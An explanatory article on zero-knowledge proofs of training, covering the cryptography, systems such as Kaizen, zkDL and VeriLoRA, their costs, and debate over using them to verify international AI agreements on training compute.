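# Zero-knowledge proof of training (zkPoT) and its proposed use in verifying AI agreements

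## What a zero-knowledge proof of training proves

A zero-knowledge proof of training (zkPoT) is a cryptographic proof that a machine-learning model was produced by running a stated training procedure on a particular data set. The person checking the proof sees neither the model nor the data. Garg, Goel and colleagues defined the notion in 2023 in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* and built a working version for a small statistical model. They had commercial uses in mind. A lender accused of running an unfair credit model may have to show that it trained the model under the required safeguards, and a company accused of copying a rival's model may want to show that it trained its own. Both need to do so without revealing the model or the data. Researchers studying AI treaties later became interested in using the same idea for far larger models.

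### Zero-knowledge proofs

zkPoT builds on the zero-knowledge proof, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined in the mid-1980s, as MIT's *the sum-check protocol* recounts. A prover makes the proof and a verifier checks it. In a standard illustration, the verifier is colour-blind and holds two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. The verifier puts them behind their back, either swaps them or leaves them, and shows them again. The prover then says whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, the prover could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the verifier is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

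*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) sets out the three properties a zero-knowledge proof needs. Completeness means an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. Soundness means a false statement passes only with very small probability. Zero knowledge means the exchange reveals nothing except that the statement is true. Many practical systems are sound only against a prover with limited computing power. Cryptographers strictly call these "arguments", but the word "proof" usually covers them too.

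A proof of knowledge shows both that a statement is true and that the prover holds the secret, called the witness, that makes it true. Some statements can be proved without a witness. For example, SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns any input into a string of 256 bits. There are more 257-bit inputs than possible outputs, so two of them must give the same output, and anyone can prove this without being able to name such a pair. In a zkPoT, the witness includes the model and the training data.

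A proof is succinct if it is far shorter, and far quicker to check, than the computation it covers. Succinctness is separate from secrecy, but Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in cryptocurrency often use "ZK" for proofs that are succinct but not secret. The best-known family of proofs with both properties is called zk-SNARKs.

The last component is the commitment, a short string that hides a value and prevents its owner from changing it later. For a large collection, the usual choice is a Merkle root. The owner hashes every item, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one string, the root, remains. The owner can later reveal a single item, with a short list of hashes to show that it belonged to the collection, and keep the rest hidden.

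### The statement and its limits

In a zkPoT, the developer gives the verifier two commitments, c_M for the model and c_D for the data set, and names a training algorithm L. The proof establishes that the developer has a model M matching c_M and a data set D matching c_D, and that M was trained on D using L.

The specification of L is public. In Garg and colleagues' formulation, it includes the model's architecture, the number of training steps, the learning rate (how far each step moves the model) and the batch size (how many records each step uses). The data, all the intermediate states and the finished weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stay hidden. Training also uses random choices, such as the order of the records, and the developer commits to these as well. The verifier can supply the random numbers, which stops the developer from picking them maliciously.

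The ordinary form of zkPoT does not hide the training procedure. Balan and colleagues consider this a limitation because the procedure is often a trade secret. They suggest, as one remedy, that a regulator could check the proof privately and publish only a certificate.

The proof also does not show whether D is biased, stolen or made up, because the commitment only fixes D's contents. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes attacks with a forged or freely chosen data set from its threat model, and describes its assumptions about the data as consistent with the existing literature on proofs of training. The commitments do allow further proofs about the same hidden objects. For instance, a developer could prove that D leaves out certain copyrighted works, or that a particular answer came from the model committed to in c_M.

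### Why training is hard to prove

One difficulty is the size of the computation being proved. A proof system works on a circuit, a fixed list of additions and multiplications, and for training that list grows with both the width of the model and the number of training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives this as the reason naive zkPoT is unrealistic for language models on the scale of Llama.

Sumcheck is one of two techniques that help with size. It reduces a claim about a huge sum to a check at one random point, and it suits machine learning well because a matrix multiplication is a collection of sums. Course notes from MIT lay out the steps, and a small example illustrates them. Let f(x, y) = 2x + xy + 3, where x and y are each 0 or 1, and suppose the prover claims that the four values of f add up to 17.

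1. The prover sums over y alone and sends the polynomial that remains, 5x + 6. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 17 (6 + 11), then picks a random x, say 4, where the polynomial equals 26.
2. The prover sends f(4, y), which is 4y + 11. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 26 (11 + 15), then picks a random y, say 7, which gives 39.
3. The verifier works out f(4, 7) directly and also gets 39.

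A prover who starts from a false total must send a false polynomial in some round. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so checking a random point almost always reveals the false one. The method saves nothing on a sum of four terms, but it needs only about thirty rounds for a billion terms. ZKProof (2020) explains that sumcheck alone is neither zero-knowledge nor succinct in the sense that matters here, but cryptographers can combine it with commitments to get both properties.

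The other technique is recursive composition, in which the proof for each training step also shows that the previous step's proof was valid. The single final proof therefore covers every step. Kaizen, a later system for neural networks, relies on this technique.

Another difficulty is that AI chips and most proof systems use different kinds of arithmetic. Most proof systems calculate in a finite field, which here means the whole numbers from 0 to q − 1 for some prime q, with results past q − 1 wrapping around to 0. AI chips use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a zkPoT for models made of decision trees, notes that floating point does not fit field arithmetic. It also notes that the same program can give slightly different results on different hardware, so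 there is no single correct record of the training to check against.

Most zkPoT systems instead use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers. With four binary places the scale is 16, so 1.5 is stored as 24 and 1.3125 as 21. Their product, 504, has been scaled by 16 twice, so the system has to divide it by 16 once to restore the scale. Since 504 = 16 × 31 + 8, the stored result is 31, which represents 1.9375 rather than the exact answer, 1.96875. Dropping the remainder is called truncation, and it has to follow every such multiplication.

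A field has no operation for dropping a remainder. To divide 504 by 16, the prover can supply the quotient 31 and the remainder 8 and prove that 16 × 31 + 8 = 504, but other pairs can satisfy the same equation in the field. With q = 10,007, a quotient of 100 and a remainder of 8,911 also work, because 1,600 + 8,911 is 10,511, which wraps round to 504. So the prover must also show that both numbers lie in their proper ranges, which adds several small checks to the one multiplication. For the remainder, the prover commits to four binary digits, shows that each digit b satisfies b² − b = 0 (only 0 and 1 do), and shows that the digits represent the remainder.

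Activation functions, the non-linear steps inside a model, cause similar problems because they involve comparisons or exponentials. The checks are also easy to get wrong. Melissaris and colleagues warn that a cheating developer can deliberately cause overflow to make a badly trained model look properly trained. They also report soundness gaps in earlier work on proofs of training and inference.

### The first protocol

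Garg and colleagues chose logistic regression, a simple model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. Training starts from some initial weights w and repeats one update for each batch of records:

w_new = w − (a/B) · Xᵀ( f(Xw) − y )

Here X is the table of features for the batch, y the true outcomes, B the batch size and a the learning rate. The function f turns the weighted sums Xw into predictions between 0 and 1, so the bracket contains the prediction errors, and the update adjusts the weights to reduce them. Normally f is a smooth curve that requires computing an exponential. The protocol replaces it with three straight pieces: 0 below −1/2, x + 1/2 between −1/2 and 1/2, and 1 from 1/2 upwards. The update then uses matrix multiplication, which is pure arithmetic, and two non-arithmetic operations, truncation and comparison.

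Existing proof methods either demanded too much of the prover or produced very large proofs. The paper estimates that zk-SNARKs take at least a thousand times as long as the training itself, and most of them need the full record of the computation in memory. An earlier attempt to prove a linear model this way ran out of memory at 2,000 data points. The alternative, MPC-in-the-head, is quick for the prover but produces a proof as large as the computation. The protocol uses MPC-in-the-head for the non-arithmetic steps and succinct proofs for the arithmetic.

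Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets several parties compute a joint result from private inputs. Each party holds a share of every number, and a small group of shares reveals nothing about that number. In MPC-in-the-head, the prover simulates all the parties and commits to a record of everything each one held, sent and received. The verifier then picks a random subset of the parties, the prover opens their records, and the verifier checks that the records are consistent. The opened records contain too few shares to reveal the secret, but if the prover faked the result, they very probably contain an inconsistency. With n parties, the reported chance of cheating this part of the protocol undetected is 2^(−n/8), which is 2^(−64) for the 512 parties the implementation simulates.

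Such parties can truncate easily. To truncate 504, they add a random mask, say 645 (40 × 16 + 5), and openly reconstruct the total, 1,149, which conceals the 504. Dividing 1,149 by 16 leaves a remainder of 13. Working on their shares, they compute 504 + 5 − 13 = 496 and divide by 16 to get 31. If the low part of the mask had been 11 instead of 5, the result would have been 32, so the result is rounded up or down at random. Real masks are much larger. Because the prover also deals out the masks, it must prove that they lie in the right range, using the same binary-digit check as before.

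Each imaginary party's data consists mostly of its share of the training data, and opening those shares would make the proof very large. The prover instead commits to the shares and uses sumcheck to prove that the parties multiplied them correctly. The length of the proof therefore depends on the number of records but not on the number of features per record.

For the main test the authors trained on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about 4 GB of data, using a single processor thread.

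| Phase | Prover time | Verifier time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online (depends on data and model) | 518 s | 24 s | 196 MB |
| Data checks (depend on data only) | 3,690 s | 2.5 s | 5.3 MB |
| Offline (before any data arrive) | not timed | not timed | under 140 MB (estimate) |
| Total | – | – | under 350 MB |

Ordinary training on the same data took about 1 second. The online phase took about 518 times as long, and the online phase and data checks together took about 4,200 times as long. Some of this overhead comes from the number system, because the 128-bit field that the protocol needs is slow on normal processors. Training in that field took about 11.5 seconds, and compared with that time the ratios are about 45 and 366. The 11.5 seconds exclude truncation and the activation function, so a complete training run in the field would take longer and the ratios would be lower still.

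All these figures omit the offline phase, which was not implemented. The paper estimates only the size of that phase's proof and says the phase would probably take the prover a lot of computation. It argues that a developer could do this work in idle time before the data arrive, which is reasonable for planning, but the developer still has to do the work. By contrast, the developer can reuse the data checks when training another model on the same data. The test was also small. With 1,024 records per batch, one pass through the data takes 256 updates, and the size of the online proof matches a single pass.

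Neural networks also consist mostly of matrix multiplications and activation functions. According to the paper, there is no fundamental barrier to extending the method to them, but it leaves that for later work.

### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes an older scheme with a different purpose, which is to let a developer show that it spent the computing effort needed to produce a model. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data each step used. The verifier later receives these records, picks some of the steps with the largest updates, requests the corresponding data and reruns those stretches. A stretch passes if the result is close enough to the saved weights.

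This scheme takes the developer much less computation than a zkPoT, because the developer trains on normal hardware with ordinary floating-point numbers and only keeps a log. But the verifier sees the intermediate weights and training data, so the scheme doesn't keep them secret from the verifier. Reruns on different hardware also don't agree exactly, so the scheme has to tolerate small mismatches, which a zkPoT in fixed-point arithmetic doesn't have to do.

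Jia and colleagues argued that forging a proof-of-learning would take at least as much work as honest training. However, later researchers produced false proofs with little work, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) recounts, and one group concluded that a full repair would require a better theoretical understanding of optimisation. The soundness of a zkPoT rests on cryptography rather than on the difficulty of imitating a training run, so forging a proof with little work would require breaking the cryptography or exploiting a mistake in the protocol.

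## Proving every training step, or only the finished model

Garg and colleagues proved one pass of training for a model with about a thousand weights. Neural networks have millions or billions of weights and train for many thousands of steps. Some cryptographers still prove every step and look for ways to do so with less computation. Others prove only a property of the finished model, which takes much less computation but shows less about where the model came from.

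### The case for the whole run

A proof of every step shows that the finished model came from a particular data set and procedure. If even one step is left unproven, the proofs may no longer show this, because the developer can swap in completely different weights at that step and the proofs for all the other steps will still be valid.

Proving that a model was trained on a particular data set also makes later questions about that data more useful. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, which works in two stages. The developer first publishes commitments to the data and weights, with proofs that the weights came from training on that data. An outside party can then request the result of any function of the data or weights, such as whether the training set contains a certain copyrighted work, and the developer returns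 the answer with another proof. Without the first stage, the developer could answer truthfully about a data set it never used for training.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, the main system for proving whole training runs of deep networks. Each training step runs a forward pass to compute the model's predictions, runs a backward pass to compute how changing each weight would change the error, and then updates the weights. After each step, the developer commits to the new weights and proves that they follow from the old weights and the batch of data. The proof goes through the computation layer by layer, using sumcheck to reduce a claim about each layer's output to a claim about its input, until only claims about committed values remain.

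Kaizen then uses recursive composition to combine the new proof with the proof of all earlier steps. The developer has to hand over only the latest proof and does not need to fix the number of steps in advance. However, checking the earlier proof becomes part of the computation to be proved. Kaizen reduces this extra work with commitments that allow many checks to be merged into one. In the February 2024 preprint, Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that Kaizen runs 43 times faster than generic recursive proofs and uses at least 224 times less memory.

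The test used VGG-11, an image-classification network with 10 million parameters, and batches of 16 images. Proving each training step took 22 minutes. The proof was 1.36 MB and took 103 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps.

Later papers quote different figures. *zkLLMPoT*, which cites the conference version from later in 2024, gives 882 seconds (about 15 minutes) per step, a proof of 1.63 MB and a checking time of 130 milliseconds. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) also gives 15 minutes, and reports that the method is 24 times faster than generic recursion and uses 27 times less memory.

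A prover working through 10,000 steps one after another would need about 153 days at the preprint's 22 minutes per step, or about 102 days at 882 seconds per step. With 16 images per step, that training would cover only 160,000 images, about three passes through CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) points out that Kaizen was tested on a smaller, simplified version of VGG-11. In the paper's own method, a trusted auditor repeats the training, with rounding controlled so that different hardware gives the same result. This took about 6 seconds per step on a comparable task, roughly 220 times faster than Kaizen, but the auditor has to see the data and the model.

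### Making each step cheaper

A developer can save time by proving many steps together. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) does this for networks that use ReLU, an activation function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. For each input to ReLU, the developer commits to its size and a sign digit, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The output is the size times the digit. An input of −3 has size 3 and digit 0, so the output is 0, while an input of 5 has digit 1, so the output is 5. The backward pass uses the same digits.

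Because the developer has committed to the values on both sides of every ReLU, it no longer has to prove the layers and steps in order. It can stack matching operations from many layers and steps and prove them with one sumcheck. Sun and colleagues tested this on a network with eight hidden layers, 10 million parameters and batches of 64, using one A100 data-centre GPU. Without stacking, each step took 49 seconds to prove. Stacking the layers within a step reduced this to 6.2 seconds, and stacking 16 steps reduced it to 0.84 seconds per step. Larger stacks didn't speed up proving further, because the GPU ran short of memory.

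zkDL has no recursion, so the verifier's work grows with the length of the run. With 1,024 steps in a stack, checking takes 0.19 seconds per step. For 10,000 steps, that comes to about 32 minutes of checking after 2.4 hours of proving, whereas Kaizen would take 153 days to prove and a tenth of a second to check. Part of the gap in proving time comes from the networks themselves. VGG-11 applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so it does more arithmetic per parameter than zkDL's network.

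*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) keeps the constant-size proof and reports proving each step much faster than Kaizen. It proves the training of recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and reuse the same weights at each position. For a 12-million-parameter model, each step took 70.1 seconds to prove, and the 165 kB proof took 20 milliseconds to check. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about eight days.

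Proving time also depends on numerical precision. ZkAudit uses fixed-point arithmetic, with tables of permitted values for rounding and activation functions. Proving one training step on one image for MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, took 47.5 seconds with a scale factor of 2^12 and 328.3 seconds with 2^15. Each additional binary digit roughly doubled the time, because greater precision requires larger tables.

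Training needs this precision because its updates are small. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of 0.01, a weight should change by 0.0001. At a scale of 2^12, that is 0.41 of a unit, which rounds to 0, so the weight doesn't change. At 2^15, it is 3.3 units, which rounds to 3. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also found that rounding to the nearest integer, instead of standard integer division, improved accuracy by up to 11%.

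### Fine-tuning language models

The systems that reach billions of parameters prove a much lighter kind of training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights and trains only small matrices added to them. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also called zkLoRA, proves the forward pass, backward pass and update for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving a step on a single training example took between 122 and 249 seconds on one A100, and checking the proof took less than 4 seconds.

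Liao and colleagues say this is about three orders of magnitude slower than ordinary fine-tuning, but the overhead appears smaller in their own figures. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the ordinary step took 0.89 seconds and the proof took 122 seconds, a ratio of about 137. Including the 156 seconds spent on commitments raises the ratio to about 312.

These times are a poor guide to how long it would take to prove that a language model was trained from scratch. In LoRA, the original weights stay frozen, so the developer can commit to them once and reuse that commitment at every step. In full training, all the weights change at every step, so the developer would need new commitments each time and would have to prove many more gradients. Memory is already a constraint with LoRA. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single LoRA step on a model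 with 7 billion parameters takes about 2.9 TB of GPU memory, summed over all layers. The proof fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports shorter times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per LoRA step. Its system recursively combines the steps into a proof of about 4–6 MB that takes under 200 milliseconds to check. The system also proves that training respected quotas on data from different sources. But Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, so it is unclear how much of the speed comes from the method.

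| System | Model | What is proved | Hardware | Proving time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (preprint) | VGG-11, 10M parameters | Full step, 16 images, with recursion | Not given in abstract | 22 min |
| zkDL | 8-hidden-layer network, 10M | Full step, 64 images, no recursion | One A100 | 0.84 s in stacks of 16 steps; 6.2 s singly |
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2, 3.5M | Step on one image, no recursion | Commodity hardware | 47.5–328.3 s |
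| SUMMER | Recurrent network, 12M | Full step, with recursion | Not given in abstract | 70.1 s |
| VeriLoRA | Language models, 3B–13B | LoRA step on one example | One A100 (80 GB) | 122–249 s |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Language model, size not reported | LoRA step and data rules, with recursion | Two to four 80 GB GPUs | 16.8–31.2 s |

The developers reported the times in the table, and the totals above for 10,000 steps are extrapolated from them. The times are not directly comparable, because a "step" covers anything from one image to 64 and only some of the times include recursion. Xia and colleagues warn that such figures also differ in hardware, security level, number format and input length. When they ran VeriLoRA on a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens (word fragments) of input, one step took 327 seconds, longer than any time in the original paper.

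### Choosing among random seeds

A developer can manipulate a model even when a sound proof covers every training step. Training programs generate their random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, from a number called a seed. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the developer trains many models with different seeds, keeps the one it likes best and proves only that run. A lender could use this to find a model that rejects a particular applicant, and the proof would be valid because the chosen run followed the training procedure.

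To measure the effect, they trained a reference model and then 1,000 others that differed only in the seed. Changing the seed could push up to 13.4% of the confident predictions to the opposite class. "Confident" here includes any predicted probability below 0.45 or above 0.55, so some of these cases may have been close calls. The attack also requires a full training run for each seed, which takes little compute for the small models in the paper but a lot for large ones.

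The attack fails if the verifier supplies the seed. But Tan and colleagues point out that the developer must then contact the verifier before training, and retrain for each additional verifier. ZkAudit uses a public source of random numbers to set the order of the data, which avoids the retraining but adds an outside party that everyone has to trust.

Another option is to derive the seed by hashing the data commitment. But a commitment includes random numbers, so the developer can keep changing those until it gets a seed it likes. Hashing the data directly prevents this, but the developer must then also prove that the hash matches the committed data, which takes a lot of computation.

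How much the problem matters therefore depends on who checks the proof. A single regulator can guard against the attack by sending a random number before training begins. The attack is harder to prevent when the proof has to convince many people who weren't involved at the start.

### Proving that a model is near the optimum

Tan and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the seed out of the proof. Training tries to minimise a loss L(w), which measures the error of a model with weights w on the training data. For some simple models the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, and honest training should end near the lowest point, w*, whatever the seed. The developer therefore proves that its model is close to w*. The slope of the loss at w limits how far w can be from w*, so neither side needs to know w* itself.

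The argument requires strong convexity, which means that the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least some m > 0 everywhere. For any two sets of weights x and y,

L(y) ≥ L(x) + ∇L(x)·(y − x) + (m/2)‖y − x‖²

where ∇L is the gradient, or list of slopes, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The bound follows in four steps.

1. Write the inequality with x = w and y = w*, write it again with the two swapped, and add the results. The loss values cancel, leaving (∇L(w) − ∇L(w*))·(w − w*) ≥ m‖w − w*‖².
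2. At the lowest point the slope is zero, so ∇L(w*) disappears.
3. The dot product of two vectors is never greater than the product of their lengths. So ‖∇L(w)‖ ‖w − w*‖ ≥ m‖w − w*‖², and dividing by the distance gives ‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖/m.
4. The value of m is usually unknown. But developers often add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss to keep the weights small, and this guarantees that m is at least λ.

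The result is

‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖/λ

For example, suppose a model has one weight, w, and the loss (w − 3)² + w²/2, so that λ = 1. The slope is 3w − 6 and the lowest point is w = 2. At w = 2.1 the slope is 0.3, so the bound puts the model within 0.3 of the optimum. The true distance is 0.1, which shows that the bound can be loose, though it never understates the distance.

A limit on the distance from the optimal model also limits how much predictions can differ. In logistic regression, the predicted probability differs from the optimal model's by at most a quarter of the distance times the length of the input vector. For an input of length 1, the prediction of a model within 0.2 of the optimum can differ by at most 0.05, which is too little to turn a prediction above 0.55 into one below 0.5.

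The developer has to prove only the gradient calculation at the finished model, however many steps training took. To keep rounding from making the bound too small, the proof tracks a lower and an upper limit for each number and uses the upper limit at the end. Compared with a proof of the whole run, the circuit was up to 246 times smaller in binary operations and up to 5 times smaller in field arithmetic.

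The method depends on convexity, and ordinary deep-network training is not convex. The loss of a deep network can have many low points and flat areas, so a small gradient does not show that the weights are near the best ones. Tan and colleagues cite research on recasting the training of some neural networks as a convex problem, but their own experiments cover only logistic regression and support vector machines, another simple kind of classifier.

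### Testing a committed language model

*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, describes a check on the finished model that does not require convexity. The auditor first chooses a measure and the range of acceptable results. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor picks the test sequences, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. Finally, the developer runs the model on the sequences and proves the result.

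The default measure is the loss on predicting the next token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 1/4, that token adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the loss, and a higher probability adds less. The auditor can instead measure, for example, the gap in loss between two groups or how well the model has memorised a given text. The developer can also prove that the model scores better than an earlier committed version.

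Generating a proof for a 512-token sequence reportedly takes 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes another 138–206 seconds for the smaller models, but the developer does this only once per model.

These timings are estimates rather than measurements of complete proofs for real models. The researchers timed individual operations on an A100, using synthetic tensors (arrays of made-up numbers) with the dimensions of real models, and added up the results. They estimated the times for some non-linear operations from measurements at other sizes. The timings also cover only one 512-token sequence. If the time rises in proportion to the number of sequences, 100 sequences would take between 68 and 98 minutes for the smaller models.

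The *zkLLMPoT* proof covers only the committed weights, the test sequences and the forward pass that connects them. Despite its name, it does not prove that training took place as described, because it leaves out the training data, the backward passes, the weight updates and the number of steps. A developer could have copied the weights from a competitor, trained on prohibited data or used ten times the compute it declared, and the proof would still be valid. Tan and colleagues' bound does tie the model to a committed data set, but it also holds regardless of the procedure or compute used to produce the weights. An agreement that limits training compute would therefore need other evidence.

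## Why treaty-verification researchers have doubted it

Some governments have used training compute to decide which AI models need closer oversight. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10^25 FLOP for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a US executive order, revoked in 2025, set one at 10^26. Both relied on developers to report their own compute, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. A treaty between rival states would need stronger evidence. zkPoT could in principle provide part of it, but researchers who design verification systems for such treaties have mostly chosen other methods.

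### What an agreement would need to check

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists what an inspector might want to know about a training run: the total compute, the contents of the data, the training method (for instance, what share of the steps used reinforcement learning) and the finished model's scores on chosen tests. Rules could combine these. For example, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write code, using more than a certain amount of compute, might have to score below a certain limit.

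A zkPoT could establish much of this for a run the developer has declared. The public specification fixes the model's size and the number of training steps, so anyone can work out the compute. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, under the EU threshold.

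*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of AI chips were as described and followed the rules, and that nobody used large numbers of chips without declaring it. The division comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states' nuclear declarations are both correct and complete. zkPoT can help show that a declaration is correct, but not that it is complete.

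A compute total may also be too coarse for checking the rules that states would want. Naci Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues this in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The paper's example rules include deploying only approved models and keeping models' written reasoning readable to human monitors. Neither can be checked from a FLOP count, so Cankaya wants evidence about each workload.

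### Why rival states might want a proof

Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which the inspected state works with all its companies to hide violations, while the inspecting state tries to steal their weights, code and data. Neither side can rely on chips that the other made. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which leaves the layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem when checking warheads without learning secret details of their design. According to Cankaya, three decades of work on electronics that both sides could trust produced only very simple chips.

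A zero-knowledge proof would avoid much of this difficulty. The developer makes the proof on its own machines and the inspecting state checks it on its own machines, so neither has to trust the other's hardware and no foreign device handles the secret data. Verification researchers have therefore kept returning to zero-knowledge proofs even while judging them impractical.

### Retraining samples on a trusted cluster

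Shavit dismissed cryptographic methods because they "suffer large efficiency penalties" and could not yet handle the largest training runs. This was reasonable in 2023, when Garg and colleagues had only just proved the training of a logistic regression model.

Shavit's own proposal relies on ordinary retraining:

1. At random times, built-in software on each AI chip saves the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory and records a hash of it.
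2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in order and regular copies of the weights. It gives the inspectors only hashes of these.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript behind each recorded hash.
4. The developer loads the transcript into a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connections. The cluster retrains some segments, checks that the results roughly match the saved weights, and tests whether the run followed the rules.

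The number of inspections looks manageable. Shavit assumes a world with 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100, a leading AI chip in 2023. A 10^25 FLOP run lasting a month would occupy only about 1,270 of them. If each chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips would hold a record of the run by the end of the month. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one such record, inspectors would need to examine about 19,000 randomly chosen chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If each inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, that requires about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed rises in proportion to the world's total computing power. The calculation also covers only runs that reach twice the limit, because weights saved before a run passes the limit are not evidence of a violation.

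Forged transcripts are a harder problem. The method builds on proof-of-learning, which attackers have already defeated. Forgery would be easier under a treaty, because a cheating developer can start from the genuine transcript and a state may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the original training cost. Shavit suggests making developers commit to their data and settings before training. He also suggests requiring the initial weights to come from a known random number generator, so that a developer can't present the last part of a long run as a complete short run. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret. Shavit leaves proving that these measures are secure as an open problem. The scheme also depends on a cluster that both sides trust, and Cankaya considers mutual trust in chips "borderline impossible" between rival nations.

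### The estimate of a 500,000-fold overhead

Baker and colleagues discuss zero-knowledge proofs only as related work, and give two reasons for doubting them. As of early 2025, the proofs still had "enormous compute overhead costs", and they exposed the model's architecture. Baker and colleagues instead propose six largely independent ways to verify an agreement: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

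The argument that proofs take too much compute relies on a rough estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a computation takes 500,000 times as much compute as the computation itself. The estimate is for inference (running a finished model), although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues later quoted it as a training overhead. It is based on zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100 GPU. Baker and colleagues assumed that this proof covered a single token. Without a proof, the same GPU reportedly generates 668 tokens per second with the same model, so proving a token would take about 536,000 (803 × 668) times as long as generating it.

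However, Cankaya and Xia et al. both report that the 803 seconds covered 2,048 tokens, which is 0.39 seconds per token and an overhead of about 260 times. This corrected figure is probably too low, because GPUs process a prompt much faster than they generate text. An A100 at half its peak speed would take about a third of a second to run the model over 2,048 tokens (about 5 × 10^13 operations), so 803 seconds is an overhead of about 2,400 times.

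Xia and colleagues directly measured overheads of 249 to 341 times for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model in zkLLM, and 5,000 to 11,100 times for a LoRA fine-tuning step on a model of that size. Both ranges depend heavily on how long the ordinary computation took. The 11,100 figure is probably too high, because it implies an ordinary step of about 0.023 seconds, while an A100 at peak speed needs about 0.09 seconds for the forward pass alone. The 249 figure is probably too low, because it implies 0.19 seconds for a single layer, which is about how long all 32 layers should take.

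The table applies these overheads to a $100 million training run, assuming that an hour of computing costs the same for proving as for training. The last column shows how much cheaper proofs would have to become to add only 5% to the run's cost.

| Basis for the overhead | Overhead | Cost of proving the run | Reduction needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues' estimate | 500,000 | $50 trillion | 10 million-fold |
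| Highest LoRA figure from Xia and colleagues | 11,100 | $1.1 trillion | 222,000-fold |
| zkLLM against estimated prompt processing | 2,400 | $240 billion | 48,000-fold |
| zkLLM against text generation | 260 | $26 billion | 5,200-fold |

The original estimate was therefore far too high, but correcting it does not change the conclusion that a developer could not afford to prove every step of a frontier run. Cryptographers have reached similar conclusions. *zkLLMPoT* calls proving the training process "prohibitively slow" and checks the finished model instead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reply that the prohibitive cost comes from earlier designs, not from zero-knowledge proofs in general.

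### Faster proofs of inference

Proofs of inference have improved quickly. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves a model's whole answer at once instead of proving the growing text again for every new token. It proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a small Gemma 3 model, 20 to 60 times faster than earlier work. Spreading the work over several machines raises the rate to 1,855 tokens per minute. But these models have only 124 million and 270 million parameters, and when Xia and colleagues tried DeepProve on a 7-billion-parameter model, it failed in every configuration.

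Xia and colleagues also list a much faster result from the company Attestable, which proves 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on one H100. Without proofs, an H100 should process a prompt for such a model at more than 6,000 tokens per second, so proving is still somewhat more than 100 times slower. If training had the same overhead, proving a $100 million run would cost more than $10 billion. The cost would probably be even higher, because every training step needs new commitments to the weights.

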